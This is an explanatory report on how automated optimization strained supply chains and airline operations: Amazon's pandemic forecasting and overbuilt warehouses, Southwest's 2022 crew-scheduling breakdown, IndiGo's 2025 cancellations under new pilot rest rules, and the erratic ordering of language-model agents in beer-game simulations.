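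Stitch Fix could rely on people because it had kept them in every decision. Amazon had removed people from most individual orders and had far too many products to bring them back, so its engineers changed the rules and limits that governed all the orders together. This approach works at a much larger scale, but someone has to work out which rule is wrong, and that can be slow. Salal Humair, a vice president at SCOT, said that hundreds of people answered questions from sellers and others, such as why their stock levels had changed, and that each question took hundreds of hours of work.

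Accounts from the rest of the industry differ on how bad the failures were. The AI consultancy Pactera Edge said that "automation is in tailspin", though a consultancy benefits if people believe this. The Benton Institute's summary also mentions companies whose automated systems were just about working, with staff making corrections by hand when necessary. These accounts show that models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly in 2020, but not how much the errors cost, because none of them gives forecast errors before and after the shift.

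### Building for the high end of the forecast

New warehouses took about 24 months to build during the pandemic, so Amazon had to decide in 2020 and early 2021 how much space it would need in 2022. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company chose "the high side" of the demand it could imagine because it didn't want to constrain customers or sellers, according to a transcript published by Metacast.

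Amazon's buildings grew from 272 million square feet at the end of 2019 to 525 million at the end of 2021, GeekWire reported from the company's filings. That is a rise of 93 percent, though the figures include data centres. In Amazon's results for early 2022, Jassy said the consumer business had grown 23 percent a year over two years, which comes to about 51 percent in total. Some of the gap is reasonable, since Amazon was selling more items per dollar and delivering more of its own parcels. But growth slowed sharply in May 2021, just as Amazon was finally getting enough space, and the company kept adding warehouses for that year's Christmas season.

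Amazon had about $6 billion in extra costs in the first quarter of 2022. Olsavsky attributed $2 billion each to inflation, having too many workers after staff returned from sick leave, and spare capacity. The spare-capacity figure was just under 2 percent of the quarter's sales. It overstates the cost of the surplus alone because it is measured against early 2021, when warehouses were unusually full. The company expected another $4 billion of these extra costs in the second quarter. The $10 billion total, which some reports linked to excess space, also includes inflation and surplus labour.

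By May 2022 Amazon was looking to sublet at least 10 million square feet of warehouse space, about 5 percent of what it had added during the pandemic, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Aims to Sublet, End Warehouse Leases as Online Sales Cool* (2022). One person familiar with the plans said the surplus could be three times as large.

The consulting firm MWPVL International, which tracks Amazon's buildings, estimated that by September 2022 Amazon had closed or cancelled 42 US sites with almost 25 million square feet and delayed another 21 with nearly 28 million (Day and Soper, 2022, *Amazon closes or abandons plans for dozens of warehouses*). Amazon said that some closures moved work to more modern buildings. It was also still opening new sites, so the count doesn't measure its total surplus.

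### Whether overbuilding was a mistake

Olsavsky said that there was little else Amazon could have done, even in hindsight. As finance chief, he had an interest in saying so, but the newsvendor rule partly supports his claim. If a missing square foot costs four times as much as a spare one, a company should build to the 80th percentile of its demand forecast, which will leave it with surplus space four times out of five. A sensible plan would therefore usually have produced surplus space, so the surplus in 2022 doesn't by itself show that the forecast or the decision was bad.

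Spare warehouses were also fairly cheap to dispose of at the time. Less than 4 percent of US industrial space was vacant, and rents had risen 17.6 percent by the end of 2021. Amazon would have had to strip out its equipment before subletting, or pay part of the remaining rent to end a lease, but it wasn't stuck with something nobody wanted. David Glick, a former Amazon vice president, predicted that the company would grow into its extra space within a year, in KSL's *Amazon's net loss prompts query*. (Glick was by then an executive at a company that arranges warehouse space on demand.)

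Critics have a better case about how Amazon responded once growth slowed. Shareholders who sued the company allege in BLB&G's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) that executives had detailed real-time data and knew by July 2021 that Amazon had overexpanded. Even if this is true, the company could have stopped work on only some sites, because builders were already working on those it had approved 18 to 24 months earlier.

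Amazon also seems to have put some of its new space where it couldn't find enough workers. According to a leaked company memo from 2021, Amazon would use up the available labour around Phoenix that year and east of Los Angeles by the end of 2022. The memo's model had been 94 percent accurate in predicting which areas were understaffed before Prime Day in June 2021. Amazon later tried to sublet space in some of the areas short of workers, according to Fortune (2022). This suggests that the company had a good forecast of its labour shortage but didn't fully use it when choosing sites, though it may have chosen many of them before the memo.

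The failures of these two years had different causes. The demand forecasts of early 2020 failed because of a distribution shift, and the optimizer based its orders on them. Space then ran short because there were too few buildings, which no buying rule could have fixed within weeks. The system failed to put essential goods first because its objective didn't include that priority, and engineers added it.

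In 2021, Amazon's managers chose to build for the high end of the forecast range. Software may well have supplied that range, since Humair said that a change of a few percentage points in SCOT's overall prediction equals several warehouses' worth of products. But choosing within the range meant deciding how much worse a shortage would be than a surplus, and Jassy's account shows that people made that decision. They had just lived through a severe shortage, and they spent heavily on spare capacity. Managers trying only to keep costs low in 2021 would not have doubled the network.

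### The system since the pandemic

Amazon now forecasts demand for more than 400 million items with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In 2025, the company announced a new version that also uses information such as weather and holiday schedules. It reported a 10 percent improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and a 20 percent improvement in regional forecasts. These are Amazon's own averages, and they don't measure how well the model handles events it has no data on. For example, SCOT's forecasting director, Abhishek Gupta, told Inside Retail that the model kept underestimating demand for clear backpacks across the United States because it had no data on Taylor Swift's tour. Fans needed bags that stadiums would allow.

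The larger change is in buying, where Amazon's researchers have used reinforcement learning to choose order quantities directly. In this method, software improves a policy by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers tested it against the existing order-up-to rule in three randomized trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

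| Trial | Deliveries in the training simulator | Profit measure | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole order arrives together after a random delay | No clear change | −15.2% | No clear change |
| 2 | Orders can arrive in parts or fall short | +3.5% | +11.1% | +3.4% |
| 3 | Same as trial 2 | +2.7% | +3.3% | +1.8% |

The first trial looks like a typical efficiency gain, with less stock and no loss of sales. (*Deep Inventory Management* gives the cut as about 12 percent for the same trial.) But its simulator assumed that suppliers always sent everything Amazon ordered. Once the researchers modelled late and incomplete deliveries, the policy in the second trial held more stock than the old rule and earned more money. The objective was still profit, so an optimizer with a narrow objective will keep slack if its model includes the risks that make slack worth having. In the third trial,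 the researchers chose a policy that they expected to hold about as much stock as the old system. It still earned more, so part of the gain came from better choices about which products to stock.

The simulations used data only up to February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic, so they trained the policies on ordinary unreliable suppliers but not on a year in which demand jumps by 40 percent and warehouses fill up.

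Amazon has records for a huge number of products but only one history of its warehouse limits, which is too little to test a method for coping with them. Eisenach and colleagues therefore generated many other possible histories and trained a network to predict the rent that would keep stock within each set of limits. In simulations, their method beat older ones, by as much as 50 percent in some cases. However, the generated histories resemble real ones, so the simulations tested the method only against limits as severe as the researchers chose to include.

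Researchers have also begun to restrict what these policies can learn. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) build results from inventory theory into the policy and find that this can make it more robust on new data and easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues similarly built the idea of a stock target into Alibaba's policy because standard methods produced orders that people found hard to understand. Alibaba has reported a full rollout, but Amazon's published results come from trials, so they don't establish how much of its buying learned policies now control.

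Amazon now sells this technology to other companies. In April 2026 AWS released Amazon Connect Decisions, a set of AI planning agents for retailers and manufacturers that includes one of SCOT's models (AWS, 2026). Each company chooses its own goals. Amazon's announcement gives the example of a rule that plans a new product's launch around the 30th percentile of demand, to reduce excess inventory by $85,000 in the first quarter. Under the newsvendor rule, that percentile is right only if running one unit short costs less than half as much as having one left over. Demand would exceed stock in 70 percent of launches. A company with a cheap substitute on the shelf might accept that, but one that judges its planners by excess inventory could choose the same percentile without considering the customers it turns away.

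In September 2026 Amazon also gave outside sellers tools that can restock products and adjust prices around the clock, within limits that each seller sets and with a record of every action, according to Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*. Those limits protect a seller from its own software, but they don't reserve space in the warehouses that all the sellers share, so Amazon might have to ration that space again in another surge.

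## Airline crew scheduling at Southwest in 2022 and IndiGo in 2025

An airline that runs short of pilots has to cancel flights, because safety rules limit how long each pilot may work. Southwest Airlines, one of the largest US carriers, cancelled about 16,900 flights over Christmas 2022 after a winter storm. It had enough crews but lost track of where they were. IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights in three days in December 2025. Its schedule needed more pilots than it had available under stricter rest rules, the second phase of which had taken effect a month earlier.

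### Planning crews at the lowest cost

Airlines schedule their crews well in advance. They first build pairings, which are sequences of flights that one crew can legally work before returning to its home base. They then assign the pairings to individual pilots and flight attendants. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson (2023), told senators in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that its crews generally work in three-day pairings.

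To choose the pairings, let c_p be the cost of pairing p, and let x_p be 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. The optimizer picks the values of x_p that

minimize Σ c_p x_p, subject to Σ x_p = 1 for every flight,

where the second sum covers only the pairings that include that flight. The cost includes pay, hotels and deadheading, in which crew members travel as passengers to reach their next flight. The rules on duty and rest don't appear in the formula because they determine which pairings are legal in the first place. A large airline has far too many legal pairings to list, so solvers usually start with a few and add others as they go. They give each flight a shadow price, much as Amazon's software does for warehouse space, and add a pairing if its flights' prices come to more than it costs.

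An airline might plan two round trips from the same base, with four two-hour flights and 45 minutes between them. One crew can start at 7:00 and finish at 17:15, within a 12-hour limit. If the airline pays crews by the day, one crew costs half as much as two, so the optimizer uses one. But if the first flight leaves three hours late, that crew would finish at 20:15, more than 13 hours after starting, so it can't legally complete the second round trip. The airline has to find another crew or cancel those two flights. If it had scheduled a second crew for them, and another aircraft was free, they could have left on time.

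An airline can make its optimizer avoid tight connections by setting a longer minimum connection time or adding a penalty for short connections to the cost calculation. The schedule will then include some slack, even where that costs more. Without either measure, the optimizer treats a 45-minute connection and a three-hour one as equally safe, and the shorter one is usually cheaper.

Recovering from a disruption is a different problem, and the optimizer has only minutes to solve it. It has to start from records of where each crew member is and how many hours each can still legally work. If those records are wrong, even the best plan based on them may be impossible to fly.

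### How many reserve crews are enough

Airlines keep some crews on call to replace those who fall ill or get stuck. US airlines decide for themselves how many, since the government sets no minimum, as Paul Hudson of the passenger group Flyers' Rights told the same Senate hearing. (Senator Maria Cantwell (2023), who chaired it, published a transcript of parts of the questioning.)

Suppose an airline has 100 crew duties to cover in a day, and each crew has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable. On average five will be missing, so ten reserves look generous. If crews go missing independently, the number missing, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that ten reserves are too few is

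P(X > 10) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed over k from 0 to 10.

Ten reserves fall short on about 1 percent of days. If the chance that a crew member is unavailable rises to 10 percent, they fall short on about 42 percent of days.

| Reserve crews | Days short if 5% are unavailable | Days short if 10% are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 94% |
| 10 | 1% | 42% |
| 15 | Less than 0.1% | 4% |
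| 17 | Less than 0.1% | 1% |

With ten reserves, doubling the absences raises the average number of duties left without a crew from about 0.02 a day to 1.2, more than 60 times as many. Under the newsvendor rule, ten is the right number of reserves for a 5 percent absence rate if an uncovered duty costs roughly 35 to 86 times as much as an idle reserve crew. An airline could therefore take cancellations very seriously and still fail because absences were twice what it had expected.

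A storm also violates the assumption of independence. If it keeps a quarter of the 100 crews from reporting, ten reserves can replace fewer than half of them, and some reserves may be stuck at the same airport. The formula gives less than one chance in ten billion of losing that many crews in a day, but Southwest lost about a quarter of its crews in December 2022.

### How a storm scattered Southwest's crews

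Southwest cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022). Watterson testified that the airline also had more employees per aircraft than ever before.

The storm hit Denver on the evening of December 21. Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, but the weather was worse than forecast, and the cold disabled jet bridges and ground vehicles. The airline cancelled nearly all its flights at Denver, its largest station, until the morning of December 23. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second largest, from midday on December 22 through December 23. A quarter of its flight crews were based at these two airports. When a crew couldn't start its three-day pairing, the flights it was scheduled to work later in other cities were also left without a crew.

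Southwest normally cancels flights in large batches, well before departure. As the storm moved east, Southwest's control centre, airport staff and crew schedulers stopped communicating effectively, and the airline began cancelling flights at the last minute. In separate testimony, also titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Casey Murray (2023), president of the Southwest pilots' union, said that schedulers had already worked out the next day's crews and that each wave of late cancellations forced them to start again.

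According to Murray, Southwest also saved money early on by using reserve pilots before offering overtime to volunteers. Reserves are already on the payroll, so using them is the cheapest way to cover a flight on any one day. But it uses up the buffer before the airline knows how long the disruption will last. Southwest reversed the policy on December 23, though Murray conceded that the breakdown was so severe that an earlier change might not have mattered.

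By December 24 the schedulers couldn't keep up. They searched records by hand to work out who could fly, while pilots and flight attendants phoned in for instructions. Some posted screenshots showing they had been on hold for eight hours or more. The office that booked crews' hotels also fell behind, so some crews had nowhere to sleep and couldn't get the rest they legally needed before flying again.

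On December 26 Southwest gave up trying to recover while flying its normal schedule. It cancelled about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days to move people and aircraft to the right places. During the breakdown it flew 517 aircraft without passengers, some of them between cities where it had cancelled the passenger flight. It returned to a full schedule on December 30.

Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights between December 21 and 31, according to Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* More than 13,000 of those cancellations came between December 24 and 29, when the storm was over. The airline's failure to recover therefore caused far more cancellations than the weather did directly.

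### What SkySolver couldn't do

Southwest used SkySolver, a tool designed by GE Digital and customized by Southwest, to reassign crews after a disruption. Travel Weekly reported that Watterson told investors the software was very good at changing future assignments but couldn't record changes after the fact.

Suppose a pilot is due to fly from Chicago to Baltimore at noon, and the airline cancels the flight at 11:30. If a scheduler enters the change before noon, the tool shows the pilot in Chicago and can assign another flight from there. If the scheduler doesn't try until 3:00, the flight is in the past and the tool can't accept the correction. Its records now show the pilot in Baltimore, so it can't sensibly plan that pilot's next flight.

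This gap does little harm as long as schedulers keep up. If they could enter 100 crew changes an hour, they would never fall behind at 80 changes an hour. At 120 an hour, they would have 480 changes waiting after a day, so a new one would wait almost five hours. By then, many of the affected flights would have left or been due to leave. Each wrong record can lead to another cancelled flight and more changes to enter, so a moderate increase in workload can make a tool that works well almost useless. Cancelling two-thirds of the schedule worked because fewer flights meant fewer new changes while schedulers cleared the old ones.

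Watterson insisted that SkySolver "didn't stop working". This was true in that the tool could still calculate, but it needed up-to-date crew records, which Southwest no longer had. Chief executive Bob Jordan said the technology was trying to solve "problems that were already in the past".

Southwest's use of a second optimizer made rescheduling harder. Dispatchers rerouted aircraft and passengers with an in-house program called the Baker, which Murray said took little account of crews. SkySolver then searched for pilots and flight attendants separately, and its results could contradict the Baker's plan. The Baker might keep a flight for which no crew was available, or cancel one whose crew was waiting at the gate.

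More reserve pilots would probably have helped little at this stage, because Southwest had plenty of spare crew but too little spare capacity in the office that tracked them. Between 1,000 and 2,500 Southwest pilots a day were travelling as passengers, according to Murray, and very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer.

The storm and the late cancellations broke Southwest's schedule, and SkySolver, the airline's crew-scheduling software, then failed to help repair it. The AI Incident Database entry that reprints The Wall Street Journal's report overstates the solver's role in its title, "Southwest Airlines Crew Scheduling Solver Degenerates Flight Network". But the pilots' union had already complained for years that SkySolver sent crews on roundabout trips as passengers, so missing records can't explain all of the tool's odd decisions.

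### Why other airlines recovered faster

Murray says other airlines used the same GE product during the storm without trouble, and Southwest's executives pointed out that other US carriers used it. The product alone can't have caused the breakdown, so something about Southwest must have contributed too.

Southwest's route network is one possible explanation. Many rivals fly mainly in and out of hubs, so when they cancel a flight, its crew is often at a hub and can take another. Southwest's aircraft and crews fly from city to city, which keeps them busy but makes a local problem harder to contain, as the aviation consultant Samuel Engel told The Wall Street Journal. Murray rejected this explanation and said the network worked well when Southwest managed it well. The two views are compatible if this kind of network needs better recovery tools than a hub network does.

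Having separate tools for aircraft and crews is a weaker explanation, because most airlines have them. Southwest's version of SkySolver was also heavily customized and near the end of its life. Southwest was less prepared for the cold than other airlines. Watterson acknowledged that they had handled the weather and Southwest had not, and said Southwest needed more de-icing trucks and better-protected equipment. Nobody has published an analysis that separates these factors.

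Southwest and the union disagreed about which failure came first. Watterson called poor preparation for winter the root cause, and Jordan said blaming technology was the biggest misconception about the event. During the crisis, however, Watterson had told employees that aircraft were available but the technology couldn't match crews to them. The cancellations after December 24 support the union on the main point. Better de-icing might have prevented the backlog, but the weather no longer explained why Southwest couldn't clear it.

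The union had been warning the company about its scheduling technology since 2014. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida set off a smaller version of the same failure, which led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million. On November 7, 2022, Murray said on a podcast that Southwest was one thunderstorm or router failure away from a complete meltdown. The union had reasons to criticize management because it bargains with Southwest over pay and conditions, but the company's own head of crew scheduling, Brendan Conlon, agreed with it about the software. He wrote to employees during the breakdown, "We have been long aware of the limitations of our current tools". Southwest had spent 2022 looking at upgrades but moved too slowly, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023).

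### The penalty and the repairs

The breakdown cost Southwest about $800 million and pushed it to a $220 million loss for the quarter. *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2023) reports that the breakdown stranded more than two million passengers and that the penalty was 30 times larger than any earlier one for consumer protection violations. Southwest owed the government only $35 million of it in cash. The department credited $33 million toward the penalty for frequent-flyer points the airline had already given passengers, and $72 million for a $90 million voucher fund for passengers it delays in future.

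The penalty was for unanswered phones, missing flight notices and slow refunds. The department had also investigated whether Southwest sold a schedule it couldn't realistically fly, but to settle quickly, it closed that inquiry without a finding. There is therefore no official ruling on how much the software or the schedule contributed. Southwest disputed many of the department's findings, Fortune (2023) reported.

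GE Digital wrote a patch that let SkySolver record past changes, and Southwest was due to start using it on February 10, 2023. The airline also strengthened the dashboard that warns managers when operations approach preset limits, improved the tools that let crews report electronically instead of by phone, and arranged extra staff to help schedulers at the first sign of a backlog. The last two measures address the backlog, which matters because someone still has to enter late corrections into the patched software.

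The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled the last $11 million of Southwest's cash penalty, crediting the airline for spending $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. The department noted that in the first nine months of 2025 Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and the share of flights completed, up from sixth and eighth respectively in 2022.

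Those rankings are weak evidence that Southwest could now survive another storm like the one in 2022. The 2022 figures include the breakdown itself, while the 2025 figures leave out the Christmas season. Good results in ordinary conditions are also a poor guide to how well an airline would recover from a severe disruption. Southwest completed 99.1 percent of its flights in autumn 2022, just before the collapse, and ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before it had made most of these repairs.

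### IndiGo's new rest rules

IndiGo's problem began with planning. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), introduced stricter limits on pilots' working hours in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025. The rules raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiGo MD Rahul Bhatia Calls For Review Of Pilot Duty Rules* (2026). They also extended the official night by an hour, to 6 a.m., and limited pilots to two landings per night, according to Sam's *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (2026).

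The Wire (2026) reports that the regulator announced the rule change in early 2024, while Sam gives early 2025. Either way, IndiGo had months to hire pilots or shrink its schedule.

IndiGo instead expanded its winter schedule, which started on October 26, to 15,014 weekly domestic departures, 6 percent more than in summer, according to Bhatt in *IndiGo crisis*. Raising pilots' weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 leaves 120 hours in the week instead of 132. If those remaining hours limit how much a pilot can fly, the same schedule needs roughly 10 percent more pilots, and a schedule with 6 percent more flights needs roughly 17 percent more, before counting the limits on night work. Airlines have said that the rules could raise their need for pilots by about 25 percent, although they have an interest in a high figure.

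In the earlier example, an airline had 110 crews for 100 duties, leaving ten in reserve. If the new rest rule means it needs 110 crews to cover those duties, all ten reserves go into the ordinary schedule. The airline employs as many people as before, but if 5 percent of crews are unavailable, it will now be short almost every day.

### The collapse in December 2025

India's civil aviation minister, Kinjarapu Rammohan Naidu (2025), told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply with the rules and was ready for its winter schedule. As the disruption grew, the DGCA put cancellations at 170 to 200 a day, according to ThePrint. From December 3 to 5, they averaged more than 800 a day. On December 5, IndiGo operated only 706 flights, no more than a third of its normal daily schedule.

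More than 300,000 people were stranded over the three days. IndiGo cancelled about 4,500 flights in the first nine days of December, and rival airlines raised their prices. Some fares passed 90,000 rupees (about $1,000), according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*. The government capped fares on December 6 and kept the caps until March 2026. Passengers paid for IndiGo's thin crew margins through these higher fares, a cost that did not appear in the airline's accounts.

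ThePrint reported that IndiGo was again operating more than 1,800 flights a day within days, but promised the DGCA fully stable operations only by February 10, 2026. The government had relaxed some of the new rules for IndiGo until that date, which immediately allowed more pilots to fly. The DGCA also cut IndiGo's winter schedule, first by 5 percent and then by 10 percent (Joy, 2025, *IndiGo crisis*).

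In the example, a cut of that size, from 100 duties to 90, lowers the number of crews needed from 110 to 99 and returns 11 crews to reserve. Hiring and training 11 more crews would take far longer.

### What the regulator meant by over-optimisation

The DGCA's inquiry listed "over-optimisation of operations" first among the causes of the disruption. It found that IndiGo's "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft and network resources" had greatly reduced the spare time in its crew schedules, according to The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026). IndiGo scheduled crews to work as much of their permitted time as possible and relied on deadheading, long duty patterns and last-minute aircraft swaps, all of which leave less room to recover when something goes wrong.

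Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an official finding that optimization caused a breakdown. But the published findings describe a management goal and don't identify a solver or its objective. Utilization is a narrow metric. It rises with every extra hour a pilot flies and doesn't measure the value of having a pilot wait at the airport in case someone falls ill. Schedulers pursuing the same goal with a spreadsheet would also have cut the spare time, though probably less thoroughly.

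The inquiry also blamed poor preparation for the new rules, weak software support, and failures of management structure and operational control, without saying how much each contributed. ThePrint reported that IndiGo admitted misjudging how many crews the rules would require, which suggests that the inputs were wrong as well as the goal. An optimizer given the correct rules and number of pilots would have found no legal way to cover the schedule. IndiGo's managers either didn't get that result or didn't act on it in time.

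The regulator, the DGCA, shares some of the responsibility because it approved the enlarged winter schedule just before its own rules took full effect. The ministry later ordered an inquiry into the DGCA.

Other Indian airlines faced the same rules, and Naidu told parliament that they were operating smoothly. SpiceJet, a much smaller rival, ran 100 extra flights for IndiGo's passengers, and Wolters Kluwer concludes that it had adapted to the rules without a comparable collapse. The comparison supports the finding against IndiGo. However, SpiceJet was struggling commercially, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026), and a struggling airline may have spare crews because it has lost business rather than because it planned for disruptions.

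### The fine, the guarantee and the changes of 2026

In January 2026 the DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million. The fine included 18 million rupees for six separate violations and 3 million rupees a day for 68 days of breaking the new rules. Those days ended on February 10, when the temporary relief also expired, so IndiGo was in effect paying a daily charge while it caught up. By the time Naidu spoke to parliament, IndiGo had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees in fares, over 30 times the fine.

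The DGCA also made IndiGo provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees. According to Sharma (2026) in *IndiGo flight disruptions*, the airline gets it back in stages as the regulator certifies reforms to leadership, staffing and fatigue management, digital systems, and board oversight. The regulator cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, and ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from that role. Elbers later left, and IndiGo appointed Willie Walsh, former head of the airline trade body IATA, to replace him.

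The reporting rules may prove more useful than the money. According to Pune Now (2026), IndiGo had to report regularly to the DGCA how much of its standby crew it was using, how many pilots it had and needed, and how many it expected to leave. Heavy use of standby crews shows that the reserve is running down while flights are still leaving on time and cancellation figures look normal.

When the relief ended in February, IndiGo said it had enough staff for stable operations, as reported in Rediff's *Enough pilots to ensure stable ops, says IndiGo* (2026). It also reduced its planned summer schedule from at least 2,370 flights a day to about 2,175, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Targets Up to 2,175 Daily Flights but Dials Down Earlier Ambition* (2026).

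IndiGo's hiring drew criticism in July. Business Today's *Inside IndiGo's FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that the airline added 18,000 flights but only 330 pilots in the financial year to March 2026. With two pilots on each flight, the new pilots could cover the added flights by making about 109 each in a year, or two a week, which is a light load. The rest rules are a bigger worry because, if they require 10 percent more pilots, an airline with 5,000 pilots, roughly IndiGo's size, needs another 500 before it adds any flights.

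India's competition authority opened its own case in February into whether IndiGo had abused its dominant position. According to Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer* (2026), IndiGo offered in July to set up a crisis group within 15 minutes of any disruption to more than 30 percent of a day's planned capacity. The group would speed up IndiGo's response to a collapse but do little to prevent one. The 170 to 200 daily cancellations the DGCA noted in December were only 8 or 9 percent of the schedule, far below the threshold.

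Relaxing the rest rules in December 2025 restored flights quickly, but it took away rest that the regulator, the DGCA, had judged pilots to need. The pilots' association ALPA India objected, saying that the DGCA had agreed only days earlier not to make exceptions for commercial reasons. The argument continued in July, when IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, said the rules made Indian aviation "uncompetitive" and asked for a review. ALPA India replied that the limits were a minimum for safety.

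Wolters Kluwer argues that IndiGo has become too important to discipline, since grounding it would strand most of the country's air passengers. IndiGo's share of the domestic market reached a record 66.3 percent in June 2026. An airline that expects relief in a crisis has less reason to pay for reserves beforehand, although the fine, the schedule cut and the removal of managers still penalized IndiGo.

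In October 2026 the DGCA extended its temporary relaxations of pilot duty rules for the industry for the third time, to March 31, 2027. They allow a third night landing in some periods if the pilot then rests twice as long as the duty lasted. The regulator has ruled out any easing after that date, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026). Airlines said recruitment had slowed.

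## AI agents that place orders in simulated supply chains

Amazon and Alibaba train their ordering policies for that one job. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can place orders without that training. It reads a description of a firm's stock, costs and recent sales and replies with a quantity to order. It can also use information that a formula can't take as input, such as a written storm warning.

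Researchers have mostly tested AI ordering agents in versions of the beer game, a classroom exercise in which human teams produce large swings in orders. The best models had much lower costs than student teams on average, but results can vary widely between identical games. In a comparison of four recent models with a simple order-up-to rule, the rule had lower costs than all four.

### Low average costs and erratic runs

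Long and colleagues replaced all four players in the beer game with copies of one language model. Each copy took one role (retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory) and placed an order every simulated week for 25 weeks. They ran each version 30 times and compared its costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

The best version of the AI agents ran the simulated supply chain at up to 80 percent lower cost than the student teams. It used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with a spending limit, a carefully worded prompt and a central program that shared customer demand information. Most of the savings came from the model, since Qwen without these additions already had costs 77 percent lower than the students'. GPT-5 mini without additions had costs 33 percent lower, while the older GPT-4o mini had costs about twice as high as the students'.

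Students are a weak benchmark, though. The players in Sterman's experiment had costs ten times those of a simple ordering rule. If the Georgia Tech students did as badly against that rule, agents with costs 80 percent lower than the students' would still have twice the rule's costs.

Costs also varied widely between games with the same customer demand, prompt and rules. GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 over 30 games, but its worst game cost 8,644, which is more than the average student team's cost implied by the percentages above.

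Giving the models more information didn't always help. Telling every firm the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models, by 7 percent for Qwen and 38 percent for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on inventory and goods in transit, which usually help people, did little to help the models and often made the swings larger.

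### How instability grows towards the factory

Long and colleagues call this problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its order for the same week varies between repeated games. If q(k,t,r) is the order that firm k places in week t of game r, the variance between games is

σ²(k,t) = Var over r of q(k,t,r).

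Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance in orders between games rises from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. Both happened in Qwen's 30 games. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders hardly differed between games, while the distributor's and factory's differed widely.

To separate the agents' own instability from their response to customers, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into two parts:

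Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)],

where D is the whole sequence of customer demand. The first part comes from changes in demand, and the second is what remains when demand is the same. Long and colleagues then fixed demand at four cases every week, which makes the first part zero. Orders still varied between games, and they varied more near the factory and later in the game. Sharing sales data, a standard remedy for the bullwhip effect, mainly reduces the first part, so it can't be expected to cure this.

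Orders vary most at the factory because errors accumulate as orders move up the chain. Suppose demand is fixed and each firm adds a random error with a variance of 1 to its order. If the firms otherwise pass on the orders they receive, the variance of orders is 1 at the retailer, 2 at the wholesaler, 3 at the distributor and 4 at the factory. If each firm also multiplies the variance of incoming orders by 2.12, the figure for a five-period forecast in the section on the bullwhip effect, the variances become 1, 3.1, 7.6 and 17.1. Instability also builds up over time, because an odd order changes the firm's stock weeks later, which affects its next decisions.

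Newer models have the same problem. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a different four-company game. When Amar replayed one of GPT-6 Luna's games with identical demand, the variance of the factory's orders rose from 6.9 to 113.4 times the variance of customer demand. Amar couldn't reliably tell how a fire at the supplier affected each model, because there were only three demand sequences and a rerun could reverse the result.

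Some of the apparent instability in Amar's first round came from a software fault. When a model failed to return a usable answer, the game recorded an order for zero units. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. A real company would have the same problem if its software treated a missing reply as a decision not to buy.

### Voting, spending limits and training

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but large differences between games remained. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so choosing its most frequent answer repeats its mistakes.

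A consistent mistake can't fully explain why the games differ, because it would produce the same bad orders in every game. The model may be almost evenly split between several orders. If it answers 8 cases 52 percent of the time and 12 cases 48 percent of the time, a vote over 100 answers still picks 12 about a third of the time, and the supply chain then amplifies the difference.

Two other remedies worked better. One was a spending limit, which blocked orders once a firm had spent its budget. The other was reinforcement learning over many simulated games. For each decision, the training software adds up the costs from that week to the end of the game and takes the negative as a reward. It then compares the reward with those for the same firm and week in a group of other games:

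advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

| Version | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
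| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
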